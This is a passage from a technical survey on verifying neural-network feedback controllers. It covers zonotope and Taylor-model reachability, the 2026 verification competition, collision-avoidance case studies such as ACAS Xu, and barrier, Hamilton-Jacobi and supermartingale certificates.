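Tools can also carry dependencies from step to step by describing the set in terms of shared symbols. System A's starting interval is x = 0.9 + 0.1β, where β lies in [−1, 1]. The command is then u = −0.45 − 0.05β. Because both formulas use the same β, their sum is 0.45 + 0.05β, which gives the exact range [0.4, 0.5].

A zonotope is the same idea in several dimensions. It is the set of all points

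c + β_1 g_1 + … + β_m g_m,

where c is the centre, the g_i are fixed vectors and each β_i ranges over [−1, 1]. A linear plant maps a zonotope to another zonotope exactly, so the rotating square causes no growth. Errors enter where the system is not linear. For a ReLU whose input z can have either sign, the tool encloses the output between two parallel lines and adds a new symbol for the position between them.

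Starting System A in [−1, 1] shows the effect, because each neuron can then be on or off. With x = β, the next state is 0.5β − 0.125β_1 + 0.125β_2, which ranges over [−0.75, 0.75]. This is tighter than the [−1.5, 1.5] from intervals but looser than the true [−0.5, 0.5]. The zonotope lets β_1 and β_2 vary independently, although the two neurons are never active together. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) reduces this kind of looseness with constraints that link neurons to each other, but so far only for networks outside a control loop. New symbols also accumulate over many steps, so tools have to merge old ones, which discards some of the dependencies they recorded.

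Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of the symbols, which helps when the reachable set is curved. Suppose the states after some step lie on the curve y = x², with x between −1 and 1. The polynomial zonotope (β, β²) is exactly this curve. An ordinary zonotope is convex, so any that contains the curve also contains the point (0, 1), midway between the curve's two ends. If there is an obstacle at that point, we cannot prove with a single ordinary zonotope that the runs miss it.

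A Taylor model consists of a polynomial p and an interval I, called the remainder, such that the true value always lies within p plus something in I. In reachability analysis, p is usually a polynomial in the starting state, as Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*. They apply Taylor models to controllers that run an optimisation algorithm instead of a network, but the arithmetic is the same. Adding two Taylor models adds their polynomials and their remainders. Multiplying them gives the polynomial p_1p_2 and the remainder

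Int(p_1)·I_2 + Int(p_2)·I_1 + I_1·I_2,

where Int(p) is an interval that contains the range of p.

The polynomial tracks how each quantity depends on the starting state, but the remainder is a plain interval, so errors that should partly cancel are added instead. If System A's state has a remainder of ±0.01, the command −0.5x has a remainder of ±0.005, and their sum has ±0.015 even though the true error has halved. After ten steps the remainder is ±0.58. Shrink wrapping counters this growth by enlarging the polynomial part until it covers the remainder, which can then restart at zero. For example, 0.45 + 0.05β with a remainder of ±0.01 becomes 0.45 + 0.06β. The set is no smaller, but the error now shrinks with the rest of the state in later steps.

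### Working backwards

A tool can also work backward, computing which states lead to the target or to the unsafe set. For System A, the states that enter [−0.1, 0.1] in one step are [−0.2, 0.2], and those that enter it in exactly three steps are [−0.8, 0.8]. The crude interval calculation failed over four steps, but after one step its set was [0.3, 0.6], which lies inside [−0.8, 0.8]. One forward step and three exact backward steps therefore prove the specification. Two forward and two backward steps do not, because the forward set [0, 0.45] is not contained in the backward set [−0.4, 0.4].

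Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) base a method on this idea in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*. They split the T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps. To prove that runs reach the target, they need a forward set that contains the true forward set and a backward set that lies within the true backward set, with the first inside the second. To prove avoidance, they need forward and backward sets that contain the true ones and do not overlap.

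The backward sets are harder to compute because many states can produce the same command, so a network has no inverse. Akinwande and colleagues first use an optimiser to find a box that contains all predecessors of the target. They then look for the largest box inside it whose forward image, computed with a sound method, stays in the target. One of their three search methods shrinks the outer box around its centre until the image fits in the target. Another samples points, keeps those that land in the target, and checks the box they span. The third handles irregular sets by finding the largest box that contains no samples that miss the target.

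The forward bounds used to check a backward step limit how large a set it can prove. With crude intervals, the largest box around zero that provably enters [−0.1, 0.1] is about [−0.067, 0.067]. This is smaller than the target, so working backwards shrinks the set. With linear bounds, the check confirms the full [−0.2, 0.2].

Every disturbance must lead into the target for a state to count as reaching it, but a state is dangerous if even one disturbance leads into the unsafe set. The paper's formal definition of a predecessor requires every disturbance in both cases, which is too weak to prove avoidance. However, the optimisation problem in the paper requires only one disturbance, so the computed outer box is the right one. The paper, from January 2026, describes its evaluation as ongoing and gives no measurements.

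### The 2026 competition

The closed-loop competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe tested four tools that use forward methods on twelve benchmarks. Every benchmark had a time limit, the longest being 40 seconds. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach, from the group behind α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. immrax uses intervals and polytopes with linear bounds.

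The table lists the time each successful proof took on selected benchmarks. It omits immrax because that tool leaves out the hold between control updates.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Navigation, standard network | 4 | 30 | 411.6 s | 134.9 s | no proof |
| Navigation, robust network | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 7.6 s |
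| Double pendulum, less robust network | 4 | 20 | no proof | 67.3 s | 824.7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33.4 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 227.2 s, smaller starting set | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof |

The navigation task isolates the effect of training. Two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, steer the same robot past the same obstacle, but the robust network was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust network about 180 times faster than the standard one, which it could verify only by repeatedly splitting the problem. CROWN-Reach had to split the problem into 640 pieces for the standard network and 25 for the robust one.

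Chaudhury and colleagues found something similar when they added the size of the computed sets to the training objective. A controller trained with a large weight on this term drove a vehicle along almost the same paths as one trained with a small weight, but its computed sets were much tighter. So retraining a network can sometimes fix a failed proof, even when the network's behaviour was already fine.

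On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while CORA took half a minute. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the starting range from ±0.4 to ±0.004 in each of the six uncertain variables, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. CORA failed on a double-pendulum benchmark that the other two solved, so it isn't better in general. The teams also tuned their settings for each benchmark, so the times partly reflect how well they tuned them.

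The cart-pole has only four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. If the computed set grew 1 per cent too much at each of the 500 steps, it would end up about 145 times too wide. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make this benchmark hard. CORA's proof covers a starting set with 40 per cent of the original width in each variable, or about 2.6 per cent of the original volume.

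Nobody has solved the docking benchmark, in which one spacecraft approaches another and must obey a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear specification, though CORA's developers also report that their computed set grows very rapidly over time. The specification may also be hard to prove because it leaves almost no slack. At the corner of the starting set nearest the other craft, the limit is about 0.403 and the highest starting speed is 0.396. JuliaReach could prove the specification after the range of starting velocities was halved, which leaves a much larger margin at that corner.

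The result on the single pendulum depends on whether the control input is held constant between updates. With continuous feedback, immrax finds a run that violates the specification, but the other three tools verify the benchmark when the input is updated every 0.05 seconds.

No network in the competition has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyse some much larger networks on their own. They also report that the set of solved instances has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

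### Aircraft that climb or descend

In aircraft collision avoidance, the controller picks one of a few commands instead of computing a number, so an enclosure can lie across the border between two commands. The tool then has to follow both possibilities, and their number can multiply at every step. Claviere and colleagues limit this number by merging sets that lie close together, which makes the enclosure looser. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, CROWN-Reach instead checks at each step that only one command is possible.

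VerticalCAS consists of nine networks, one for each previous advisory, with five hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The required vertical gap of more than 100 feet has to hold for every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools did not cover all these choices. They assumed either that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, or that the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together, called the worst:

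| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | verified | verified |
| −22.5 | verified | falsified |
| −25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 | falsified | falsified |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight cases, and JuliaReach agrees on the four it tried, which use only the middle acceleration. The falsified cases refute the full specification, because the pilot may make those choices. The verified cases do not prove it, even at −19.5, because the pilot could mix choices, and coming closer at one step might trigger a stronger advisory at the next.

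The two fastest descents reveal little about the networks, because no controller could meet the specification there. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is a third of gravity, about 10.7 feet per second squared. With this acceleration, an aircraft that starts 133 feet above the other one and descends at 28.5 feet per second is still 109.9 feet above it after one second, but only 97.5 feet after two. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above and descends at 25.5 feet per second also fails, with 99.5 feet of separation after two seconds. From every start at 22.5 feet per second, the strongest acceleration keeps the aircraft at least 105 feet apart, so the outcome depends on the advisories and the pilot.

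*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) introduced VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS as open-source stand-ins for systems that were not public. It reports reachability proofs that both are safe. These proofs are compatible with the competition's results because the competition forbids a small vertical gap even many seconds before the aircraft are close horizontally.

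### Aircraft that turn

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that gives horizontal turn commands. Its original design used a lookup table of about 2 gigabytes. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need about a thousandth of the memory. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons, and the system selects one based on the previous command and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude. Once per second, the selected network commands a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

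Claviere and colleagues applied forward reachability to a version with five of these networks. They cut the starting set into 198,764 boxes, followed each one separately, and split any box for which the proof failed. They proved safety for 90.3 per cent of the starting set. For the rest, the enclosures may have been too loose or the aircraft may really collide, and the method doesn't distinguish between these cases.

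Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from the collisions instead. They made the task easier for the controller by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each command at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. An encounter starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and counts as a collision if they are ever at the same altitude and within 500 feet horizontally.

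Their method never has to analyse the inside of a network. It rounds the state to the centre of a grid cell before passing it to the network, so that all states in a cell get the same command. The search then works as follows:

1. Cut the set of collision states into small pieces.
2. For a piece and a possible last command, compute the exact set of states one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on each grid cell that this set touches, and discard the cells where they would give a different command.
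4. Repeat from the remaining states until none are left, or until the aircraft are far enough apart for an encounter to begin.

Step 2 is exact because, at a fixed turn rate, the aircraft's positions and velocities follow linear equations, which are easy to reverse. If no states remain for any piece, the rounded system never collides. If the search reaches a valid start, Bak and Tran replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the replay is safe, they make the grid finer and search again.

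With cells 500 feet wide, covering all speeds and headings took 1,267,200 pieces. The search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one collision, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft flies too slowly to get out of the way. Extending the system's range might fix this.

In a more worrying case, a fast intruder approaches from behind when the slower aircraft is already clear of its path. The networks command a long right turn that brings the slower aircraft back toward that path, and the two end up 254 feet apart. Without any turn, they would have passed about 4,260 feet apart, as calculated from their starting positions and velocities. A system that prevents many collisions on average can still cause new ones.

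In a third collision, the aircraft itself flies at 964 feet per second, and the final separation is 498.5 feet, just inside the limit. In the fourth, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second, and the collision takes 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before the end, the command switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and its bearing, one of the network's inputs, jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

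Random simulation finds some of these failures, but rarely the unusual ones. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude and found about 17 collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch. The intruder flew at least 927 feet per second in every equal-altitude collision they found, so the simulations would have missed a case like the one at 390 feet per second.

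Bak and Tran obtained a proof for aircraft that fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes. But the proof has two gaps. It covers only the rounded system, and the original networks may behave differently within a cell. It also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second, so they could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets.

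The collisions they found do not depend on either approximation, because the replay uses the original networks and the aircraft are too close at one of the checked moments. A manufacturer could close the first gap by keeping the rounding step in the finished controller. The controller would then behave like a lookup table without having to store one, though it would probably perform slightly worse.

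## How is a reach-avoid specification proved without a time limit or under random noise?

Forward reachability follows the system step by step, so its proofs end at the time limit. A proof for unlimited time uses a function of the state whose conditions compare each state only with the next one, like the decrease condition on a Lyapunov function. For avoidance, this function is called a barrier certificate. If the function must also decrease outside the target, it can prove that the system reaches the target. Under random noise, the proof uses a version that decreases on average.

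### Barrier certificates

Write g(x) for the state that follows x in the closed loop. A barrier certificate for an initial set X_0 and an unsafe set X_U is a function B with these properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every x in X_0.
- B(x) > 0 at every x in X_U.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x)) ≤ 0.

Every run starts in the set where B ≤ 0 and can't leave it, so no run becomes unsafe. This set contains all the reachable states and may be much larger, but nobody has to compute the reachable states. Lyapunov functions inspired barrier certificates, according to Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*.

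System B, the vehicle that passes an obstacle, has a barrier certificate that is easy to check by hand. Define

Q(x, y) = y + 0.3 ReLU(4 − x).

On the actual runs, Q is the lateral position y plus all the sideways movement still to come. In one step, y grows by 0.3[ReLU(4 − x) − ReLU(3 − x)]. Since x grows by 1, the other term of Q, 0.3 ReLU(4 − x), becomes 0.3 ReLU(3 − x). The two changes cancel, so Q is constant along every run. It is at least 1.4 on the initial set. On the unsafe set, x is at least 4, so Q = y, which is less than 1. Therefore B = 1 − Q is at most −0.4 on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. Since B is also constant along every run, the vehicle avoids the obstacle for all time.

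The same check catches the error that 41 test runs missed in the first section's faulty version of this controller. At x = 0 and y = 0.302, the faulty controller moves the vehicle to y = −0.398, and B rises from −0.502 to 0.498. A sound verifier must bound B over the whole box of starting states, including this state, so it can't verify the condition.

In continuous time, it is enough for B never to increase along a run. Because a run must cross B = 0 to become unsafe, it is also enough to check only the states where B = 0, provided B strictly decreases there. Requiring only that B not increase at those states is too weak. For example, if ẋ = 1 and B = x³, a run that starts at −1 reaches the unsafe state 1, even though the rate of change of B, 3x², is 0 at x = 0.

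### Adding the target

A barrier certificate doesn't prove that a run reaches the target, because a parked vehicle also avoids the obstacle. If System B's target is x ≥ 7, the function 7 − x can prove that runs reach it. The function is positive outside the target and falls by 1 at every step, so every run from x = 0 arrives after seven steps. Neither this function nor the barrier certificate needs an equilibrium, and System B has none.

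A single function can prove both parts. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, define a reach-while-avoid certificate as a function V, together with constants α > β and ε > 0, such that

- V(x) ≤ β at every x in X_0;
- V(x) ≥ α at every x in X_U;
- V(g(x)) ≤ V(x) − ε at every x outside the target with V(x) ≤ β.

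V must also have a lower bound. Each run starts with V at most β, and V falls at every step until the run reaches the target. V therefore never rises to α, so the run avoids the unsafe set on the way. Because V has a lower bound, it can't fall forever, so the run must reach the target.

For System B, one can add the countdown to a multiple of the barrier:

V = (7 − x) + 20(1 − min(Q, 1.4)).

V is −1 on the initial set and greater than 1 on the unsafe set. It falls by 1 per step because Q is constant. Since V is greater than −8 everywhere outside the target, a run that starts at −1 must be in the target by step 7, and it arrives at exactly that step. The barrier term has a weight of 20 because V must be lower at the start than beside the obstacle, while the countdown alone is 7 at the start and as low as 1 beside the obstacle. Any weight above 15 is enough to correct this.

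The table compares the conditions with those of Lyapunov's theorem.

| | Lyapunov function | Barrier certificate | Reach-while-avoid certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguished point | The equilibrium, where V = 0 | None | None |
| Required values | Positive everywhere else | At most 0 on the initial set, positive on the unsafe set | At most β on the initial set, at least α on the unsafe set |
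| Required change per step | V shrinks by a fixed proportion on the whole certified set | B stays at or below 0 once it is there | V falls by a fixed amount outside the target, wherever V ≤ β |
| What it proves | Convergence to the point | Avoidance forever | Arrival, and avoidance until then |

V can't decrease at an equilibrium, so any equilibrium with V ≤ β must lie in the target, where the certificate doesn't have to decrease. The verifier has to prove a decrease of at least ε however close the state is to the target, which avoids the vanishing margin that makes Lyapunov functions hard to verify.

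The conditions also don't constrain the system after it reaches the goal. Mandal and colleagues formally define their task as reaching the goal and always avoiding unsafe states, but a system that jumps straight from a goal state to an unsafe one can satisfy all the conditions above. Their certificates therefore prove avoidance only until the system reaches the goal, which is enough for a spacecraft that docks and stays docked.

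### Certificates for spacecraft docking

Mandal and colleagues applied these certificates to a 12-kilogram spacecraft that has to dock with another. The state is its two position coordinates and two velocities relative to the other craft, which sits at the origin. The controller sets a thrust of up to 1 newton in each direction. The spacecraft has to enter a square with 0.7-metre sides around the origin without exceeding a speed of 0.2 + 0.002054d metres per second, where d is its distance from the origin in metres.

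Before training any certificates, they simulated 4,000 runs for each of several network sizes. The controllers learned to dock easily, but they didn't learn safety reliably. One with two hidden layers of 32 neurons docked in every run but obeyed the safety rule in only 5 per cent of them, while one with two layers of 64 neurons did both in every run. Docking took at least 50 steps on average, so a proof that unrolls the loop would have to cover many steps, and many runs followed spirals that don't suit a simple proof by induction.

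Mandal and colleagues chose a controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and a certificate network with two layers of 30. They kept the networks small so that Marabou, a verifier for ReLU networks, could check the conditions. Training followed the usual cycle of counterexamples, except that they added several points around each counterexample so that the networks would also learn the right behaviour nearby.

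Two changes made the method work. One is filtering, which uses a simple test to set V to −10 on the goal and 1.2 on the unsafe set, and uses the network only for other states. The condition on unsafe states then holds by construction, and training no longer has to push V down on the goal. In these experiments, the unsafe set also includes all positions outside a square that extends one metre beyond the starting square on each side.

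Each experiment had five trials of up to 12 hours. Without filtering, one of the 25 trials succeeded, with starting positions within 1 metre of the origin in each coordinate. With filtering, all five trials succeeded at 2 metres, two of five succeeded at 3 metres, and none succeeded at 4 or 5 metres.

The other change is composition, which divides the trip into stages:

1. Train and verify a controller and certificate for a small starting square around the goal.
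2. Take the states with V ≤ β under this certificate as a new, larger goal.
3. Train another controller and certificate that bring the craft from a larger starting square to the new goal.
4. Repeat until the starting square is large enough.

The craft starts with the outermost controller it needs and switches to the next one inwards each time it reaches an intermediate goal. Each stage takes finitely many steps, so the whole trip does too. Five stages covered starting positions up to 11 metres from the origin in each coordinate. The reported time of 5.7 hours counts only the fastest of the five trials at each stage, so it applies only if the trials run in parallel.

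The certificates prove that the system eventually reaches the target, but not within a useful time. Mandal and colleagues chose ε = 10⁻⁷ and α − β = 10⁻⁵. With that ε, V could take ten million steps to fall by 1. Margins this small are acceptable in exact arithmetic, but 10⁻⁷ is about the spacing between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 1, so rounding in the real controller could matter. The proof also covers only the moments when the controller acts, not the motion in between.

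This success is consistent with the 2026 competition, where no tool solved the docking benchmark, because the competition's problem is different. Its craft starts much farther away, at almost 100 metres, and the tools have to verify a given controller, whereas training here may change the controller until a proof succeeds. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, a companion paper by Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), reports that several methods based on reachable sets also failed on its version of the problem.

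The companion paper gives another proof, by k-induction, that the craft eventually docks. This method analyses k consecutive steps from an arbitrary state instead of a whole run from a starting state. The proof uses the distance |x| + |y|, so the controller was rewarded in training for reducing that distance. The starting radius was also cut from 150 metres to 5 metres, and the controller no longer received its speed and the current speed limit as inputs, because these could encourage irregular paths. The proof does not show that the craft obeys the speed limit.

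### Hamilton-Jacobi value functions

Training a certificate is a guess that may fail. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes a function directly from the specification. Let l(x) be a safety margin, positive outside the unsafe set and at most zero inside it, and let r(x) be a target margin, positive inside the target and at most zero outside. For a closed loop without disturbances, the reach-avoid value of a state x at time t, with time limit T, is

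V(x, t) = max over τ in [t, T] of min{ r(x(τ)), min over s in [t, τ] of l(x(s)) }.

The inner minimum is the smallest safety margin up to time τ. V is therefore positive exactly when the run is inside the target at some time τ and has stayed safe until then. The size of V measures the run's slack. For System B with l = max(4 − x, x − 6, |y| − 1), r = x − 6.5 and T = 8, the run from y = 0.2 has the value 0.4, which is its clearance from the obstacle.

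In discrete time, one can compute V backwards from the time limit. At the last step V_T(x) = min{l(x), r(x)}, and before that

V_k(x) = min{ l(x), max{ r(x), V_{k+1}(g(x)) } }.

The present state has to be safe, and the run must either be in the target now or reach it successfully from the next state. In continuous time, the same reasoning gives a partial differential equation with two inequalities built in:

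min{ max{ ∂V/∂t + H, r − V }, l − V } = 0.

The term H is called the Hamiltonian and describes how fast V changes with the motion of the state. If the engineer is still looking for a controller, H is the result of a game in which the command u tries to raise V and the disturbance d tries to lower it:

H = max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

For avoidance alone, the target terms drop out, which leaves min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0.

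A fixed controller removes the maximum over u, because the command is always π(x). Without disturbances, nothing remains to optimise, and H is ∇V · f(x, π(x)). Simulating the run from a single state then gives that state's value. But a proof requires the value at every starting state, and the standard way to get it is to solve the equation on a grid.

The size of the grid limits the method. With 100 points per coordinate, four state variables need 10⁸ values, or about 0.8 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. Six need 8 terabytes, and the twelve of a quadrotor would need 10²⁴ values. Fixing the controller makes the work at each point easier but doesn't reduce the number of points. A strict proof must also bound the error in the numerical solution.

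### Controllers that misjudge the state

So far the controller has known the true state. A camera-based controller acts on an estimate, and the usual Hamilton-Jacobi game doesn't allow for this, because it lets the best command depend on the true state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid the difficulty by fixing the controller. They model the estimate as x + e, where e is an error within known bounds. The closed loop is then

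ẋ = f(x, π(x + e), d),

and both e and d are disturbances that try to make the system fail. The Hamiltonian is the minimum of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d) over both.

For a simple controller, such as a linear one, they compute this minimum exactly. They also obtain the worst errors, which give a concrete counterexample if the system is unsafe. For a neural network the minimum is hard to find, so they use a neural network verifier to compute a box of commands that contains π(x + e) for every allowed e, then minimise over the whole box. This can only lower the Hamiltonian and hence V, so the method may classify a safe state as unsafe, but never an unsafe state as safe.

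System A's controller gives the command −0.5x, so if the estimate of x is off by at most 0.1, the box extends 0.05 on either side of the command. With several commands, the box also contains combinations that the network never produces, which makes the analysis more conservative.

Lin and colleagues apply the method to a rover with a neural controller and to an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from images taken by a camera on the wing. They argue that their approach is less conservative than box or zonotope enclosures because they aim to compute the exact set of unsafe states. That advantage holds for systems with few state variables, where a fine grid is computationally feasible.

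The guarantee also depends on the bounds on e containing every error that occurs in operation. Lin and colleagues point out that one can always choose bounds large enough, but doing so requires knowing how large the errors can get, and a network that was not trained on fog may make errors nobody planned for. If the bounds are very wide, the analysis may find no safe states.

### Why a certificate bounds the probability of failure

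If random noise acts on the plant, the specification usually requires success with probability at least ρ from every starting state. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues introduced a certificate for this, the reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a function V, nowhere negative, such that

- V(x) ≤ 1 at every x in X_0;
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) at every x in X_U;
- the expected value of V at the next step is at most V(x) − ε, at every x outside the target with V(x) < 1/(1 − ρ).

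A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given its history, is never above its current value. To see why the conditions guarantee success with probability ρ, let λ = 1/(1 − ρ) and stop each run at the first step N when the run is in the target or V has reached λ. Let Y_k be the value of V at step k, or at step N if the run has already stopped. Y_k is a supermartingale because it falls by at least ε on average at each step until the run stops, then stays constant.

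By step k, the expected value of Y has fallen by at least ε times the expected number of steps taken. Y starts at no more than 1 and can't become negative, so the expected value of N, the number of steps before the run stops, is at most 1/ε. The run therefore stops with probability 1.

The run also stops at a value of λ or more with probability at most 1/λ = 1 − ρ. The expected value of Y_k is never above 1, and a higher probability of Y_k being λ or more would by itself push it above 1. So with probability at least ρ, the run stops in the target without V ever having reached λ, which means it has never been in the unsafe set.

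Consider a vehicle whose distance from its target is a whole number. At each step, the distance falls by 1 with probability 0.8 and rises by 1 with probability 0.2. The vehicle starts at distance 2, and distances of 7 or more are unsafe. Three certificates give three different bounds:

| Certificate | Value at distance 7 | Proven probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| V = x/2 | 3.5 | 71.4% |
| V = 2^(x−2) | 32 | 96.9% |
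| V = 3^(x−2) | 243 | 99.6% |

The true probability is about 99.91 per cent. A steeper certificate gives a better bound, as long as it still decreases on average. Here, the exponential certificates decrease on average for any base between 1 and 4.

The proof requires stopping the process. Neustroev (2026), in *The Treachery of Certificates*, warns that people often confuse the certificate, a fixed function, with the supermartingale, a random process built from it. The same function can give many supermartingales, depending on how one stops or shifts the process. In the proof above, V may rise again after the run reaches the target, so someone who treats V along the whole run as a supermartingale would wrongly conclude that the run avoids the unsafe set forever with probability ρ.

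### Logarithmic certificates

The example also shows why high probabilities are hard to verify. For ρ = 0.999999, V has to rise from at most 1 on the initial set to at least a million on the unsafe set. If the two sets are one unit apart, V must be extremely steep somewhere. The usual verifier computes the expected decrease at the centre of each grid cell and uses a Lipschitz constant to extend the result to the rest of the cell, so a steep V needs tiny cells.

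Badings, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train a network W to represent the logarithm of V. It has to rise only from 0 to ln(1,000,000), about 13.8. The decrease condition becomes

ln E[exp(W(next state))] ≤ W(x) − ε,

where E stands for the expected value over the noise. This is harder to satisfy than a decrease in the average of W itself, because the exponential gives rare bad outcomes more weight. But the smaller range more than makes up for it. If W can change by at most c within a cell, then V can change by at most a factor of e^c, so the allowance for error is small wherever V is small. A plain Lipschitz bound on V has to use the same large allowance everywhere. In an example with ρ = 0.9999, the logarithmic version allows cells more than 60 times as wide in each coordinate. With two state variables,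 that means over 3,600 times fewer cells.

Badings and colleagues also tightened the bounds on the Lipschitz constants. The simplest bound multiplies the steepness of the layers, as if the most sensitive neuron in one layer always fed the most sensitive neuron in the next. They instead give each neuron a weight that reflects how much it affects the output. They also use the identity ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, which lets them combine neighbouring layers exactly for the linear half. For one small network in the paper, the simple bound is 10, the weights reduce it to 6, and both ideas together reduce it to 4, which is the true constant.

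The table gives results for problems with two state variables. The earlier method is the paper's own implementation of the original supermartingale approach. A probability counts as verified if at least eight of ten attempts finished within 30 minutes.

| Problem | Highest probability, earlier method | Time | Highest probability, new method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% | 699 s | 99.9999% | 42 s |
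| Linear system, harder layout | none | – | 99.9999% | 175 s |
| Pendulum | 80% | 721 s | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 80% | 252 s | 99.9999% | 137 s |

The method becomes less reliable with more state variables. With three, it reached 99.9999 per cent on one problem but only 99.99 per cent on a planar robot. With four, half of the attempts verified 99.99 per cent within 90 minutes. The logarithm makes each cell larger, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

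The training procedure changes the policy when a proof fails, although the paper's title refers to verifying a policy. The controller that ends up with a proof may therefore differ from the one the engineer supplied. This makes the procedure useful for building a safe controller, but not for checking one already in use.

### Which conditions should a certificate satisfy?

Cao and colleagues compare several proposed alternatives to the reach-avoid supermartingale. The simplest uses two functions, like the barrier and the countdown for System B. One bounds the probability of ever leaving the safe set, and the other falls on average until the run reaches the target.

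Requiring a barrier function to prove safety for all time is too strict when the system can't stay safe forever. For example, if the noise is normally distributed and the safe set is bounded, a large enough disturbance will eventually occur, so many systems leave the safe set with probability 1. The barrier function then can't prove any positive probability of success, even if the system nearly always reaches the target first. The method suits targets that the system doesn't leave once it reaches them, such as the final state of a computer program.

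The reach-avoid supermartingale doesn't have this defect, since its conditions only need to hold until the system reaches the target. But it assumes a known set that the system never leaves, whatever the noise, and such a set may not exist. If noise can push the state outside the region where V is defined, the expected next value of V is undefined. One remedy is to define V everywhere and require V ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) outside the region, which treats leaving it as a failure.

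Another condition avoids the assumption by using a discount factor λ between 0 and 1. It asks for a bounded function h that is at least ρ on the initial set, at most 1 on the target and at most 0 on everything unsafe. At safe states outside the target, it requires

h(x) ≤ λ E[h(next state)].

Applying this repeatedly until the run stops at some step N gives ρ ≤ E[λ^N h(x_N)]. The term inside the brackets is at most 0 if the run becomes unsafe, and the discount shrinks it to 0 if the run never stops. Only runs that reach the target can contribute a positive amount, and each contributes at most 1, so the probability of reaching the target safely is at least ρ. The discount weakens the bound when runs take a long time, so λ should be close to 1.

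Cao and colleagues note that, for a single starting state, a suitable h and λ always exist if ρ is strictly below the true probability. Whether the same holds for a set of starting states is an open question. Even when a certificate exists, a computer may not find it.

For fixed λ, the condition is convex in h, so any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. If the plant is polynomial, semidefinite programming can therefore search for a polynomial h. The supermartingale condition is not convex, because the set of states where V must decrease depends on V itself.

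In one of their experiments, a two-variable state has to reach a small disc inside a larger safe disc. The method that requires staying safe forever found no certificate at any of the three probabilities they tried. The discounted condition proved a success probability of 65 per cent, using a degree-16 polynomial and about 18 seconds of computation.

Neural certificates failed on this problem and on a second one. Cao and colleagues used hidden layers of only four or eight neurons and stopped after ten rounds of training, whereas Badings and colleagues used three layers of 128 neurons. So the failures mainly show that very small networks with little training weren't enough.

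### Noise in continuous time

A proof for a discrete-time model doesn't automatically carry over to a plant that moves continuously under noise. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, work directly with stochastic differential equations. In one dimension such an equation has the form

dX = f(X) dt + σ(X) dW,

where f gives the average motion, σ the strength of the noise, and W is Brownian motion, a path made of independent random movements. The expected rate of change of a function V is then

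GV = f V′ + ½σ² V″.

The second term appears only when there is noise. If V curves upwards, random movements in the two directions don't cancel, so noise raises V on average. For example, if dX = −X dt + 0.1 dW and V = x², then GV = −2x² + 0.01. This is positive when |x| is below about 0.07, so V stops decreasing on average before it reaches 0.

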